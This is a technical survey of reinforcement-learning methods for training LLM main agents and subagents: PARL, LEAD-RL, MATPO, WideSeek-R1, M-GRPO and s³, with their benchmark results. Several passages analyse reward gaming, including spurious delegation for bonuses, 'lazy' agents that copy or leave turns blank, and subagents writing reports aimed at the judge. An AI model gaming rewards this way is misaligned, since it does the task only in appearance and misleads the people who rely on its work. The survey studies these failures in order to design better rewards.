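The second and third runs use the same number of subagents and do the same amount of work, but the uneven split saves only six steps. A main agent therefore has to judge how long each part will take as well as how many parts there are. The number of critical steps also depends on when the subagents start. If the main agent starts two of the 10-step subagents, waits for them to finish, and then starts the other two, the run takes two stages of 11 critical steps each, or 22 in total.

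The last run shows why idealized speedup would make a poor reward. The four redundant subagents double the speedup from 3.7 to 7.4, but the answer arrives no sooner and is no better. Critical steps stay at 11, so the extra work doesn't improve the main agent's result on that measure. Once the bonuses are gone, PARL's reward formula doesn't penalize redundant subagents either, as long as none of them takes longer than the slowest useful one. The Kimi team's general training recipe rewards using fewer tokens, but the PARL formula has no such term.

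Critical steps are only a rough guide to waiting time. Opening a web page and analyzing a video each count as one step, although one may take far longer than the other. The measure also assumes enough machines to run every subagent at once.

### Training on tasks that favor teams

The limit on critical steps has an effect only if the tasks are long enough to exceed it. The Kimi team therefore created training tasks that are hard to finish one step at a time. Some require a wide search through many independent sources, and others a deep search in which several lines of reasoning come together only at the end. The team also included tasks modeled on real work, such as analyzing long documents and downloading large numbers of files. The prompts contain no instruction to work in parallel. *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot AI's post announcing the model, describes the limit as a bottleneck that makes sequential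 work impractical.

This also makes spurious parallelism less rewarding. With a limit of 20 critical steps, the balanced team in the example above finishes in 11, but an agent that needs 41 steps reaches the limit before it finishes. If working alone never succeeds, a main agent that gives its subagents trivial tasks and does the real work itself earns only the two bonuses, which total 1.0 in the earlier table, while dividing the work properly still earns 1.2.

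A main agent trained mostly on tasks that benefit from splitting may not learn when to leave a task whole. *Kimi K2.5* reports that accuracy and the average amount of parallel work both rose steadily during training. Both would rise whether the main agent learned to recognize which tasks to split or learned to split nearly everything. Distinguishing the two would require measuring how often it uses subagents on tasks that gain nothing from them, which the paper does not report.

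Instructions given outside training also encourage the main agent to split tasks. In the team's evaluations, the description of the tool for assigning tasks recommends launching several agents at once "whenever possible, to maximize performance". In one demonstration, the main agent analyzed 32 videos of a computer game, 24 hours in all, by starting a subagent for each. Its written reasoning shows that it was following a file with instructions to use parallel subagents for large videos. The demonstration shows that the model can manage 32 subagents, but is weak evidence that it learned when to start them.

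### From small subagents to large ones

Most of the computation in a PARL run produces text that is not used in the training update. In one of the Kimi team's evaluations, the main agent can take 15 steps and each subagent can take 100. With 20 subagents, that allows up to 2,000 subagent steps, over 99% of the total. To save computation, the team first trained the main agent with small models as subagents, then switched to larger ones. The training system can also shift computing capacity between the main agent and its subagents, and it manages up to 100,000 agent tasks at once.

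The main agent has to adjust when training switches from small to large subagents. Small subagents might need short tasks and detailed instructions, and a main agent used to them could divide work too finely for more capable ones. The team does not report the sizes of the models or compare the result with training on large subagents from the start.

### What the trained swarm achieved

*Kimi K2.5* compares the swarm with the same model working alone on three tests. BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. WideSearch tasks require collecting many facts, and the item-level F1 score combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of required items that the agent found. Swarm Bench, Moonshot AI's own test, includes reading more than 100 documents and writing texts of over 100,000 words.

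| Test | One agent | Swarm | Step limit for the main agent | Step limit for each subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% | 15 | 100 |
| WideSearch (item-level F1) | 72.8% | 79.0% | 100 | 100 |
| Swarm Bench | 41.6% | 58.3% | 100 | 50 |

The swarm was also faster than a single agent, reaching a given F1 score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times sooner. Its advantage grew as the target score rose from 30% to 70%, while the single agent's running time roughly quadrupled. The technical report presents these figures as execution time, while Moonshot AI presents them as a reduction in critical steps that leads to a similar time saving.

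Much of the swarm's gain on BrowseComp comes from keeping the main agent's context window from filling up, but a single agent can get most of this benefit by clearing its own window. The single agent had a window of 256,000 tokens, and any question that overflowed it counted as a failure. When the Kimi team instead let the agent discard its history and continue, its score rose from 60.6% to 74.9%. This cut the swarm's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5, on a test that the team ran only once.

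On WideSearch and Swarm Bench, the single agent could not clear its context window, and the team reports no comparison that corrects for this. Swarm Bench probably favors the swarm most, because its tasks involve so much text and its designers built it to reward parallel work.

The comparisons also do not control for token use. *Kimi K2.5* gives step limits but no token totals for the swarm. If every subagent has a 256,000-token window, a main agent with 20 subagents can draw on about 5 million tokens of context. Moonshot AI tells customers that swarm tasks use significantly more credits than ordinary agent tasks. The swarm's higher scores may therefore come partly from extra computation. A later section discusses matched budgets, which address this problem.

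The team also did not report how well the swarm performs without PARL. An untrained main agent with the same tools and subagents might already beat a single agent. The rising training scores suggest that PARL improved on that untrained baseline, but no published test measures by how much. Moonshot AI gives another pair of BrowseComp scores, 15.9% for a single agent and 33.3% for the swarm, with about 40% fewer critical steps. It doesn't identify the model or the settings, so these scores are hard to compare with those in the technical report.

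### Later Kimi models

Moonshot AI has continued to use PARL but published little more about it. Its *Agent Swarm Capabilities* credits the method for the larger swarm in Kimi K2.6, in which the main agent takes only 15 steps. According to Claw Times, the K2.6 swarm scored 86.3% on BrowseComp.

Moonshot AI still names PARL as the training method now that the swarm runs on Kimi K3, but it is unclear whether the company repeated the training for K3 or adapted what it had. The abstract of the technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks but does not mention swarms. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, an independent account of the report, adds that the training harness was built from interchangeable modules, one of which provides subagents, and that different groups of tasks used different combinations of modules. K3 may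 therefore have practiced with subagents on some tasks during its general training. The account also describes how Moonshot AI trained nine separate models by reinforcement learning and then combined their skills in one, but it mentions no separate reward for splitting a task.

K3's results also change the comparison between swarms and single agents. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), reports a BrowseComp score of 91.2% without mentioning a swarm, which is higher than both earlier models scored with one. K3 is much larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters to K2.5's roughly 1 trillion, so this does not show that swarms have stopped helping. But K3 also has a context window of 1 million tokens, and it scores 90.4% without clearing or shortening its history. Clearing the history raised K2.5's score by 14.3 points, while compressing it raises K3's by only 0.8. A swarm built on K3 therefore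 has much less to gain on this test from keeping the main agent's context window free.

Two reasons to split the work remain: speed, and tasks too large even for the longer window. In one of the launch post's examples, K3 used more than 20 subagents at once to analyze 391 gravitational-wave events. Neither the post nor Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives a swarm score to compare with K3's score when working alone.

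### Other main agents and the decision to stop

Few other projects train the main agent's decisions directly. Of the 84 works in Zhang's full collection, which includes benchmarks and older research, eight direct their training signal at the main agent and 23 at individual agents. Zhang lists Puppeteer, HALO and ParaManager among the methods that study both how to reward a team and how to organize it. They provide only indirect evidence on how to assign credit.

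PARL shows why the decision to stop needs separate attention. None of the methods in Zhang's survey explicitly trained it. Suppose a main agent would answer correctly 70% of the time after one round of reports, and a second round would raise this to 72% but double the tokens used. Once PARL's bonuses are gone, the reward depends only on the result, so the second round increases the expected reward whenever it fits within the step limit. If each extra round reduced the reward by 0.05, stopping would be the better choice.

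A developer could use replays to train the decision to continue for another round, as with the decision to start a subagent. The credit for continuing would be the average gain in score from another round, minus a penalty for the resources that round uses. The developer would still have to decide how much a correct answer is worth.

There has been more progress on a related problem, training a single agent to use fewer tokens. *Kimi K2.5* describes a method called Toggle, which alternates between two kinds of training. In one, a correct answer earns a reward only if it stays within a token budget. The budget is based on the lengths of the model's earlier correct answers to the same problem, and it applies only to problems the model already solves often enough. In the other, the model can use tokens up to the general limit. The Kimi team alternates because models trained only under tight budgets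 failed to use extra tokens well on harder problems. Toggle shortened the output of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model, by 25 to 30% with little effect on its scores.

K3's training also used token budgets. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, an attempt that exceeded its budget received a reward of −1, and gradually lowering the budget produced versions of the model that use less effort. A main agent could learn to finish sooner from such a limit, but it would still need a way to tell whether the next group of subagents is likely to find anything new.

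## Can the main agent and its subagents be trained together?

PARL updates the model only on what the main agent writes. Joint training also updates it on what the subagents write, so the two roles can adapt to each other. The main agent can learn to give instructions that its subagents follow well, while the subagents learn to write reports that the main agent can use.

Joint training also avoids a mismatch between training and use. Developers often run the same model as both the main agent and the subagents. Suppose they train it only as a main agent, with an older copy as the subagents, and then use the new version in both roles. The main agent then has subagents it never trained with, and their behavior has changed as a side effect of training the model as a main agent. Developers could keep the older copy for the subagents, but then they would have to run two models.

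The model also learns from the subagents' text, which makes up most of a typical rollout.

Joint training can be unstable and can make it unclear which agent deserves credit, which is why the Kimi team froze its subagents. One role may also end up doing all the work, in which case the system has the overhead of several agents without any division of labor.

### Filtering the team's credit

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, compared main-only and joint training directly. They also proposed a form of joint training called LEAD-RL, which uses a judge to decide how much of the team's credit each subagent receives:

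1. One model plays both roles, with different instructions for each. It produces four complete rollouts per question, with up to 16 subagents in each.
2. A second model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, checks each final answer against the reference answer. GRPO's formula turns the four results into a team advantage, A, for each rollout.
3. The main agent receives A unchanged.
4. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with a different prompt, labels every subagent report as helpful, neutral or harmful. A helpful report gives accurate, supported information that advances the research. A harmful one makes a confident claim that is seriously misleading. Everything else is neutral, including any label that the judge gives with a confidence below 0.8.
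5. A formula, the gate, sets the subagent's credit from A and the label. The credit is max(A, 0) for a helpful report, A for a neutral one and min(A, 0) for a harmful one.
6. The training software scales the subagents' credit and updates the model on both roles at once.

For example, suppose that two of the four rollouts succeed. The team advantage is then +1 for each success and −1 for each failure, and the gate gives these results:

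| Label | Successful rollout (A = +1) | Failed rollout (A = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | 0 | −1 |

A subagent no longer gets credit for a misleading report just because the main agent ignored it and found the right answer, or blame for a useful report when the main agent later made a mistake.

The scaling in the last step keeps large teams from dominating the update. The software divides each subagent's credit by the number of subagents in the rollout with nonzero credit, then multiplies the result by a weight that falls from 0.4 to 0.2 during training. If the successful rollout contains one report of each kind, the helpful and neutral reports each get 0.4/2 = +0.2 early in training, while the main agent gets +1.

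The gate can only remove credit or blame. It gives zero credit to a helpful report in a failed rollout, so the model does not learn to write more reports like it. As with ordinary GRPO, the model also learns nothing from a question on which all four rollouts fail, even if the reports are good.

Over many rollouts, the gate works much like a reward for the label, although Wu and colleagues stress that final-answer correctness is the only reward and that the labels merely filter it. Suppose that half of all rollouts succeed and that a certain kind of report has no effect on the result. Its credit would average zero without the gate, but with the gate the average before scaling is +0.5 if the judge labels such reports helpful and −0.5 if it labels them harmful. The subagents therefore learn to write reports that the judge labels helpful, whether or not the main agent benefits.

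### LEAD-RL on BrowseComp

The main experiment used Ling-3-Flash, a model with 124 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues first gave it supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then trained it further in three ways with the same data:

| Training | Accuracy | Critical steps per question | Helpful reports | Harmful reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 72.50% | 403 | 27.1% | 12.9% |
| Then main agent only | 70.39% | 422 | 27.4% | 11.2% |
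| Then both roles, shared credit | 71.00% | 323 | 21.2% | 13.8% |
| Then both roles, gated credit (LEAD-RL) | 73.49% | 244 | 31.5% | 9.9% |

Two of the three kinds of reinforcement learning made the model less accurate. LEAD-RL raised its accuracy by one percentage point, or about a dozen questions.

Differences this small could be due to chance. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so the standard error of an accuracy p is √(p(1 − p)/1,266), or about 1.25 points when p is near 73%. The difference between two independent results has a standard error of about 1.8 points. By this estimate, LEAD-RL's gain is 0.6 standard errors over SFT, 1.4 over shared credit and 1.7 over main-only training. Since all the models answered the same questions, a question-by-question comparison would be more precise. For example, if LEAD-RL and the shared-credit model disagreed on 20% of the questions, the standard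 error would fall to about 1.3 points, and the gain of 2.5 points would be about two standard errors. At the same rate of disagreement, the gain over SFT would still be less than one standard error.

These estimates don't include variation between training runs, because Wu and colleagues describe only one run of each kind, with 35 updates for main-only training, 34 for shared credit and 60 for LEAD-RL. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that gated credit works better than shared credit, but almost none that joint training with shared credit works better than main-only training, since those two results differ by only 0.6 points.

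The fall in critical steps is much larger. The LEAD-RL model needed 39% fewer than the SFT model, although its reward did not favor short runs. Wu and colleagues suggest that more reliable reports make follow-up searches unnecessary, but they did not measure this. Before any training, the model needed 251 critical steps and scored 58.0%. SFT raised its accuracy to 72.5% and its critical steps to 403. LEAD-RL then kept the accuracy while bringing the steps back to their original level. The reduction may not last in longer training, because critical steps began to climb again after about 50 updates without a lasting gain in accuracy.

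### A judge that knows the answer

The judge sees the question, the reference answer, the subagent's instructions and report, and excerpts from what the subagent's tools returned, but not the team's final answer. Knowing the reference answer lets the judge recognize a misleading report without repeating the research. Labeling a report also takes much less computation than the replays used to calculate counterfactual credit. The judge's instructions limit how much the reference answer can influence a label. A report that states the right answer without evidence is labeled neutral, while a well-supported report that rules out a plausible wrong answer is labeled helpful.

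Because it relies on a reference answer, the method also suits only questions with one known answer, not tasks such as writing a literature review or a business plan. The judge also scores reports with hindsight. Its instructions list confidently endorsing a wrong candidate as harmful, so a subagent that drew a reasonable conclusion from misleading sources could lose credit. The judge reads at most 8,000 characters of evidence per report, so it can miss support that appears late in a long web page.

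DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only judge in the experiment. It labeled the reports and scored the final answers, both during training and in the BrowseComp test. The accuracy figures are probably sound, because matching a short answer to a reference leaves little room for error. The shares of helpful and harmful reports are weaker evidence, because they rely on the same standard that guided the training. Wu and colleagues do not compare the labels with human judgments or repeat the training with another judge.

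### With and without subagents

Wu and colleagues also tested whether training makes subagents more useful, by running the same models on BrowseComp with delegation turned off and on:

| Model | Without subagents | With subagents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-3-Flash, untrained | 59.0% | 58.0% | −1.0 |
| Ling-3-Flash after SFT and LEAD-RL | 66.5% | 73.5% | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2% | 71.2% | +6.0 |
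| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.4% | 75.3% | +7.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 63.2% | 72.3% | +9.1 |

Subagents slightly lowered the untrained model's score but raised the trained model's by seven points. Training also made the model a better researcher on its own, raising its score by 7.5 points without subagents, compared with 15.5 points with them.

The three larger models gained about as much from subagents, although Wu and colleagues had not trained them for this harness. Training therefore brought the smaller model's gain from delegation up to about what larger models already achieved. Most of that improvement probably came from SFT, after which the model already scored 72.5% with subagents. Wu and colleagues give token counts only for the runs with subagents, so the table does not show how much extra computation the seven points required.

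### Imitating recorded delegation

*SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model can learn by imitation, without any reinforcement learning. The starting model, Tongyi DeepResearch, has 30 billion parameters and could already search the web well. But it never started a subagent, even when given a tool for doing so and detailed advice on delegation, so reinforcement learning would have had no delegation to strengthen.

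Lan and colleagues therefore recorded other runs in which models did delegate. In their harness, the main agent had to explain why each subtask mattered, what it had already established and which directions it had ruled out. Subagents had to cite a source for every important conclusion. These instructions had a large effect even on a model they had not trained. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 47.7% on 200 BrowseComp questions without subagents, 50.0% with only a tool for starting them and 57.7% with the full instructions.

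Some recordings used the same model in both roles. Others paired a strong main agent with weaker subagents, and Lan and colleagues kept only the main agent's part of these. They reasoned that unreliable subagents would force the main agent to divide tasks more carefully and check more of the results.

They then discarded every run with a wrong final answer, along with runs that repeated the same tool call or cited nonexistent sources. This filter has the same weakness as a shared team reward. The model can still learn to imitate a misleading report if the final answer was right, and it never trains on a good report from a run that failed.

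Fine-tuning raised the model's score on BrowseComp from 43.4% to 68.1%. On 200 of the questions, it scored 52.0% with delegation turned off, while the original model scored 43.5%. Like LEAD-RL, training on the recordings therefore taught the model skills that also help an agent working alone, even though every recording came from a run with subagents available.

### One model in both roles

Two earlier projects trained both roles together with the same credit for every agent. Mo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization*, introduced a method called MATPO. One model with 14 billion parameters acts as a planner, which hands out one subtask at a time, and as a worker, which searches the web. Each planner run gets an advantage from GRPO's formula, and all the workers it started receive the same advantage. Mo and colleagues trained the model on MuSiQue questions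 and compared it with a single agent that they trained with ordinary GRPO:

| Test | Single agent | MATPO |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA-text (tasks for a general assistant) | 32.16% | 42.60% |
| WebWalkerQA (finding information within websites) | 30.14% | 33.00% |
| FRAMES (questions that combine several sources) | 56.22% | 63.64% |

The largest gain was on GAIA-text, the smallest test, which has only 103 questions. Some of the improvement also depended on how the planner and workers exchanged text. Accuracy was higher when each worker was given the user's original question along with its subtask, and when it finished by writing a summary. Without a summary, the planner sometimes received an unfinished tool call instead of an answer. Even after training, the planner sometimes noticed a mistake in a worker's report but accepted the report anyway. Mo and colleagues suspect this happened because the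 harness presented worker reports as messages from the user.

In *WideSeek-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to subagents that work in parallel. Their main agent has no search tool and can only start subagents, up to ten at a time. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on an equal mix of ordinary questions that need several linked facts and requests to fill in a table. The table requests came from a set of 20,000 that they had generated automatically. The reward is mainly the item-level F1 score of the final answer.

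If every agent had equal weight in the update, a rollout with 20 agents would have ten times as much influence as one with 2. Xu and colleagues observed that main agents trained this way tended to keep starting subagents without improving the answer, so they average over the agents in each rollout to give every rollout equal weight. They also leave out subagents that ran over their limits in an otherwise valid rollout, which keeps the most obvious failures from earning credit. This is a simpler version of the filtering in LEAD-RL and needs no judge.

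Their item-level F1 scores on WideSearch make it possible to separate the effect of training from the effect of having a team:

| | One agent | Team | Gain from the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.1% | 31.2% | 11.1 |
| Trained model | 28.1% | 40.0% | 11.9 |

The trained entries come from two models. Xu and colleagues trained one to work alone and the other to act as both main agent and subagent. Training helped the team only slightly more than the single agent, adding 8.8 points compared with 8.0. In LEAD-RL's experiment, by contrast, subagents became beneficial only after training. One likely reason for the difference is that Xu and colleagues' main agent has to delegate even before training, on tasks that are easy to divide. The comparison also favors the team in computation, since the trained team averaged 91 turns per task while the single agent averaged 7 of the 50 it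 was allowed.

Xu and colleagues also swapped the trained and untrained models between roles. Using the trained model only as main agent or only as subagent raised the F1 score by similar amounts, and using it in both roles raised it most, so training had improved the model in both. The experiment does not show that the main agent and subagents had to be trained together, because training them separately might work just as well.

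### A separate model for each role

*Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses separate models for the main agent and the subagents, each starting from the same 30-billion-parameter model. Separate models can specialize, and an update to one role cannot damage the other. However, they need more hardware: each role used 32 GPUs, while the single-agent comparison used 32 in total.

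Their method, M-GRPO, rewards the main agent mostly for a correct answer. A subagent's reward is

0.1 × valid format + 0.4 × correct team answer + 0.5 × judge's score for the subtask

A subagent earns 0.6 for excellent work on a team that fails and 0.5 for useless work on a team that succeeds. Hong and colleagues found the balance between the last two terms crucial. Too much weight on the team's answer made the updates noisy, while too much on the judge's score let subagents earn high rewards for work that did not help the team.

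Rollouts contain different numbers of subagent runs, but Hong and colleagues wanted batches of a fixed size. Their software therefore adjusts every rollout to eight subagent runs, copying some at random if there are too few and dropping the excess if there are too many. This gives every rollout equal influence, but it leaves some runs out of the training data and counts others several times.

Hong and colleagues found that training both the main agent and its subagents gave better results than training only the main agent on GAIA and two other tests of web research. Both versions earned higher rewards than a single agent on the training tasks. The paper presents these results as curves without a table of final scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

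LEAD-RL and M-GRPO both did better than main-only training, but both also used a judge to assess the subagents' work, so their advantage may come from the judge as much as from joint training. MATPO and WideSeek-R1 used no such judge, but their experiments do not include main-only training. Only Wu and colleagues directly tested joint training with just a shared score, and they found that it made almost no difference to accuracy.

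### When one role stops contributing

A shared score can rise while one agent does less and less. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found this in ReMA, an existing system in which two copies of one model take turns on a mathematics problem. One plans and checks progress, and the other is supposed to do the calculations. After joint training, the second agent, which they call a lazy agent, often left its turn blank or copied what the planner had written, and the planner did the calculations itself.

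They measured each agent's contribution by preventing the model from attending to one turn and recording how much its predictions for the next turn changed. Before training, both agents had a substantial effect. After training, the calculating agent's effect was much smaller than the planner's. Training also lowered accuracy on MATH500 slightly, from 75.0% to 74.4%. Instructions not to give trivial responses raised it to 75.6%.

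Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to ReMA's update rule, which divides the credit for each rollout by its number of turns so that long conversations do not dominate. If one successful rollout has two turns and another has six, each turn in the first gets a weight of 1/2 and each turn in the second gets 1/6, so the same opening move is reinforced three times as strongly in the shorter rollout. Blank and copied turns tend to occur in short conversations, so a success with a lazy agent influences later behavior more than a success in which both agents worked.

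This explanation is incomplete, because although Zhang and colleagues claim that the rule favors short rollouts among failures too, the same arithmetic penalizes each turn of a short failure more heavily. The overall effect depends on how often short rollouts succeed. Removing the division reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Their full method, which scored 78.4%, also gives each turn credit for its influence on the next one and rewards the calculating agent for discarding its earlier work and starting again when that helps.

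Xu and colleagues similarly divide by the number of agents. This could in principle teach a main agent to use too few, but in their experiment the average number of subagents per task rose from 7.2 to 14.1 during training.

### One average for different roles

Unlike roles can also destabilize training when they share one average. *Dr. MAS* shows why with a formula for the typical size of an agent's update. If the average and variance of the reward are μ and σ² over all rollouts, and μₖ and σₖ² over the turns that agent k took, then the mean squared size of the agent's update is multiplied by approximately

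(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

Suppose that 16 of 20 rollouts succeed, and that the team calls in a checker only for its 5 weakest drafts, of which one succeeds. The overall average is 0.8 and the checker's own average is 0.2. Both variances are 0.16, so the factor is (0.16 + 0.36)/0.16 = 3.25. The shared average and the checker's own average give the checker very different advantages:

| Result of a rollout with a checker | Shared average | Checker's own average |
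|---|---|---|
| Success | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| Failure | −2.0 | −0.5 |

With the shared average, the checker's advantages are mostly large and negative, and large updates in the same direction can change the model abruptly. Using the checker's own average brings the factor to 1, and its rare successes then produce the largest updates.

The formula leaves out a correction for any link between an agent's reward and how sensitive its text is to an update, which was small in the experiments. Separate averages largely removed the sudden jumps in update size there. They also raised average accuracy over plain GRPO by 5.6% in mathematics and 15.2% in search.

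The same problem can arise with subagents if a main agent starts more of them when a search is going badly. M-GRPO avoids this by using separate averages for the main agent and the subagents.

### Waiting for the slowest agent

Most of the time in joint training goes into generating rollouts. Xu and colleagues needed about 3,000 H100 GPU-hours to train their 4-billion-parameter model, and rollouts took up nearly 90% of each training step. With 32 GPUs and 150 updates, that works out to about four days, or 38 minutes per update, including around 34 minutes of rollouts. Mo and colleagues used 128 A800 GPUs for their 14-billion-parameter model.

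A few slow agents account for much of the waiting. In the simplest arrangement, the model cannot be updated until every rollout in the batch has finished, and a rollout cannot finish until its slowest subagent does. Each LEAD-RL update uses 128 rollouts with up to 16 subagents each, or as many as 2,048 subagent runs. If one run in a thousand gets stuck on a slow website, a batch of 2,048 runs has an 87% chance of containing at least one stuck run, compared with 12% for a batch of 128 single-agent runs.

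Failures can do more damage than delays. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *AgentJet* that many training systems run the agents' browsers and databases on the same machines as the model, so one crash can stop the whole training run and lose all progress since the last saved version. Their system runs the agents on separate machines, so developers can replace a failed machine while training continues.

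AgentJet also saves computation in the update. An agent sends its conversation history to the model again on every turn, so the recorded data contains the same text many times. Merging the repeated parts made updates 6.25 times faster on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. This helps less when rollouts take up most of the training time. If the update takes 10% of the total time, making it 6.25 times faster reduces the total by about 8%.

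Deeper teams add to the difficulty. Xu and colleagues did not let subagents start subagents of their own, because doing so severely destabilized training.

### Learning from old versions

Developers can avoid the waiting by letting rollouts and updates run at the same time. Fu and colleagues cite a three- to fivefold speedup for search agents with AReaL, an earlier system that works this way. The disadvantage is that the data can be stale, because the model may have changed several times by the time a long rollout ends. It then learns from choices that it might no longer make.

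GRPO and similar methods partly correct for this by using the ratio of a token's probability under the current model to its probability under the version that generated it. If the probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, the ratio is 1.5. Xu and colleagues limit the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.28 in their update rule, which prevents the model from moving much further in a direction it has already taken.

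In a team, the ratio does not correct for changes in what an agent reads from the other agents. For example, a main agent may have learned to check every figure because an earlier version of its subagents often made mistakes. If the current subagents are more reliable, training on the old rollouts still rewards the extra checking. Training only the main agent avoids this error because the subagents stay the same.

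Hong and colleagues found that their synchronized system learned better than an earlier version that used older data. The earlier version also lacked their method for adjusting the number of subagent runs, so the older data may explain only part of the difference. Xu and colleagues waited for every rollout to finish, accepting the delays because they considered stability more important than speed.

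## Can agents learn to coordinate without a leader?

Jha and colleagues tested whether a team of agents could learn to organize itself without a leader. In their method, s³, each agent decides when to work alone, when to send a message and when to read one.

### How the team runs

The agents work asynchronously. Each one continues as soon as its own tool result comes back, so a slow agent does not hold up the others. When a message arrives, the harness notifies the recipient in its context of the sender and the number of unread messages, but does not show their contents. The recipient can open them or keep working. An agent that stops without calling a tool becomes idle and uses no tokens until a new message wakes it.

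All the agents generate text on the same server, so a few long outputs could keep the other agents waiting. To prevent this, the harness splits each agent's output into requests of at most 1,024 tokens. It inserts notices at the breaks, so a message can interrupt an agent in the middle of a long thought.

In every attempt, the agents get new names, drawn at random from agent_1 to agent_64, and each sees its teammates in a different order. With fixed names, the model could learn a convention such as "agent_1 collects the answers", which would make that agent a leader.

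The prompt gives the agents some guidance. It describes the shared goal, suggests useful kinds of message and tells the agents that they may work alone. For one of the two tasks, it also includes an example message to the whole team.

### Rewarding the best result

Every agent on a team receives the same reward:

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the team's token allowance used)

S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeds scores 0.875 if it uses half its allowance and 0.75 if it uses all of it, so any success scores higher than any failure.

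Because S depends on the team's best result, a second agent that finds the same answer doesn't increase it. If the reward were the sum of the agents' results, four copies of a correct answer would earn four times as much as one, and larger teams would earn more just for being larger. An average would reward each agent for its own correct answer, which Jha and colleagues expect would encourage agents to solve the problem separately and then argue until they agree. The choice between a sum and an average matters only when team sizes vary, because GRPO's formula cancels out a constant factor. Every team in their training had four agents, so either would have had the same effect.

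A team rewarded for its best result counts as successful even if three of its four agents submit a wrong answer. When nobody can check the answers, a user who received all four would not know which to trust.

The token penalty applies only to teams that succeed. When all eight attempts at a hard problem fail, every team scores 0 and the group has no effect on the model. If failing teams were penalized too, the team that gave up first would have the highest reward, so training would teach agents to give up early.

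The token penalty has the most influence on problems the team already solves reliably, where training mostly teaches it to use fewer tokens. If all eight attempts succeed, their rewards might range only from 0.97 to 0.99. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so these small differences produce advantages about as large as the difference between success and failure would.

### Two tasks that scale differently

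In the first task, which Jha and colleagues call information aggregation, each agent receives a private number from 1 to 99, written out in English. The team succeeds if any agent submits all the numbers in ascending order. Sorting them is easy, but an agent first has to hear from every teammate and keep track of whose number is whose.

Suppose that each transfer of a number works with probability q, independently of the others. A transfer includes sending the number, reading it and recording it correctly. In a team of N agents, one agent needs N − 1 transfers, so it hears from everyone with probability q^(N−1):

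| Reliability of one transfer (q) | 4 agents | 8 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 73% | 48% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 93% | 86% |
| 0.993 | 98% | 95% | 90% |

In a team of sixteen, an agent has a 90% chance of collecting every number only if transfers fail less than 1% of the time.

The team has a better chance, because any member can submit the list. If all transfers were independent, at least one of sixteen agents would succeed about 97% of the time at q = 0.9. But transfers to different agents tend to fail together, since an agent that never sends its number withholds it from everyone. Jha and colleagues therefore give only an upper limit for the team's success rate, N × q^(N−1). At q = 0.9, this limit stays above 100% until the team has 35 agents, so it doesn't explain failures in smaller teams. It does show that the success rate must eventually fall toward zero if q stays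 the same while the team grows.

In practice, q is also likely to fall as the team grows. If every agent sends its number to all the others, a team of four has 12 deliveries and a team of sixteen has 240. Each agent has more to read but no more tokens to use, and it has to keep count of more senders before it can answer.

In the second task, agents search a tree of rooms for an exit. Each junction has three doors, and a corridor of ten moves leads from one junction to the next. After three levels of junctions, the tree ends in 27 rooms, one of which is the exit. All agents start in the same room, but each moves through its own copy of the tree, and the team wins as soon as one agent reaches the exit. The shortest route takes 30 moves. A full search takes up to 780, which is usually more than a single agent can make with 8,192 tokens.

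Any agent could find the exit alone, so adding agents helps even if they don't exchange messages. To show that coordination helps, the team therefore has to beat best-of-N, the best result from the same number of agents working independently. Messages are worth sending only if they keep agents from searching the same rooms.

### Learning to pool numbers

Jha and colleagues trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on the number task, always in teams of four. They compared s³ with two other training methods, using the same number of attempts for each. In one, the model imitated everything that successful teams wrote. In the other, agents could still exchange messages, but each earned a reward only if its own list was correct.

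| Training | Success with four agents |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Individual reward | 13% |
| Imitating successful teams | 35% |
| s³ | 93% |

The differences are far too large to come from luck in the test, which gave each team six attempts at 32 new problems. But there was only one training run of each kind, so the size of the differences might change in another run.

Only about 3% of the early attempts succeeded, or seven of the 256 teams in each update, so imitation had few examples to use at first. It also reproduced the redundant messages in those examples and made no use of the failed attempts.

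The untrained teams failed mostly because at least one agent never sent its number, although the prompt told agents to share it. Part of the cause was that a teammate's message often interrupted an agent's first thought, which typically ran to 700 words or more. The agent then turned to its inbox, and about 40% of interrupted agents never sent their own number, compared with about 12% of the others.

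Training with s³ removed this problem. By the end of training, the first thought had shrunk to about 65 words, so agents sent their numbers before any notice could arrive. In about 80% of teams, each agent sent one short message to everyone else, and a typical team used only about 3% of its token allowance. Early in training, the few teams that already worked this way succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than teams that exchanged direct messages on the same problem, so the shared reward could reinforce this approach.

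In 71% of the remaining failures, an agent had received every number but wrote one down wrongly in its answer. The example message in the prompt also caused mistakes. Its number, forty-two, made up a quarter of all the misstated numbers across the three kinds of training.

### Larger teams than in training

The trained model still worked in somewhat larger teams. It succeeded at least 85% of the time with six agents and about 55% of the time with eight, while the model trained by imitation succeeded about 2% of the time with eight. With twelve agents, the trained model's lead fell to 18 percentage points, and with sixteen, none of the methods did well.

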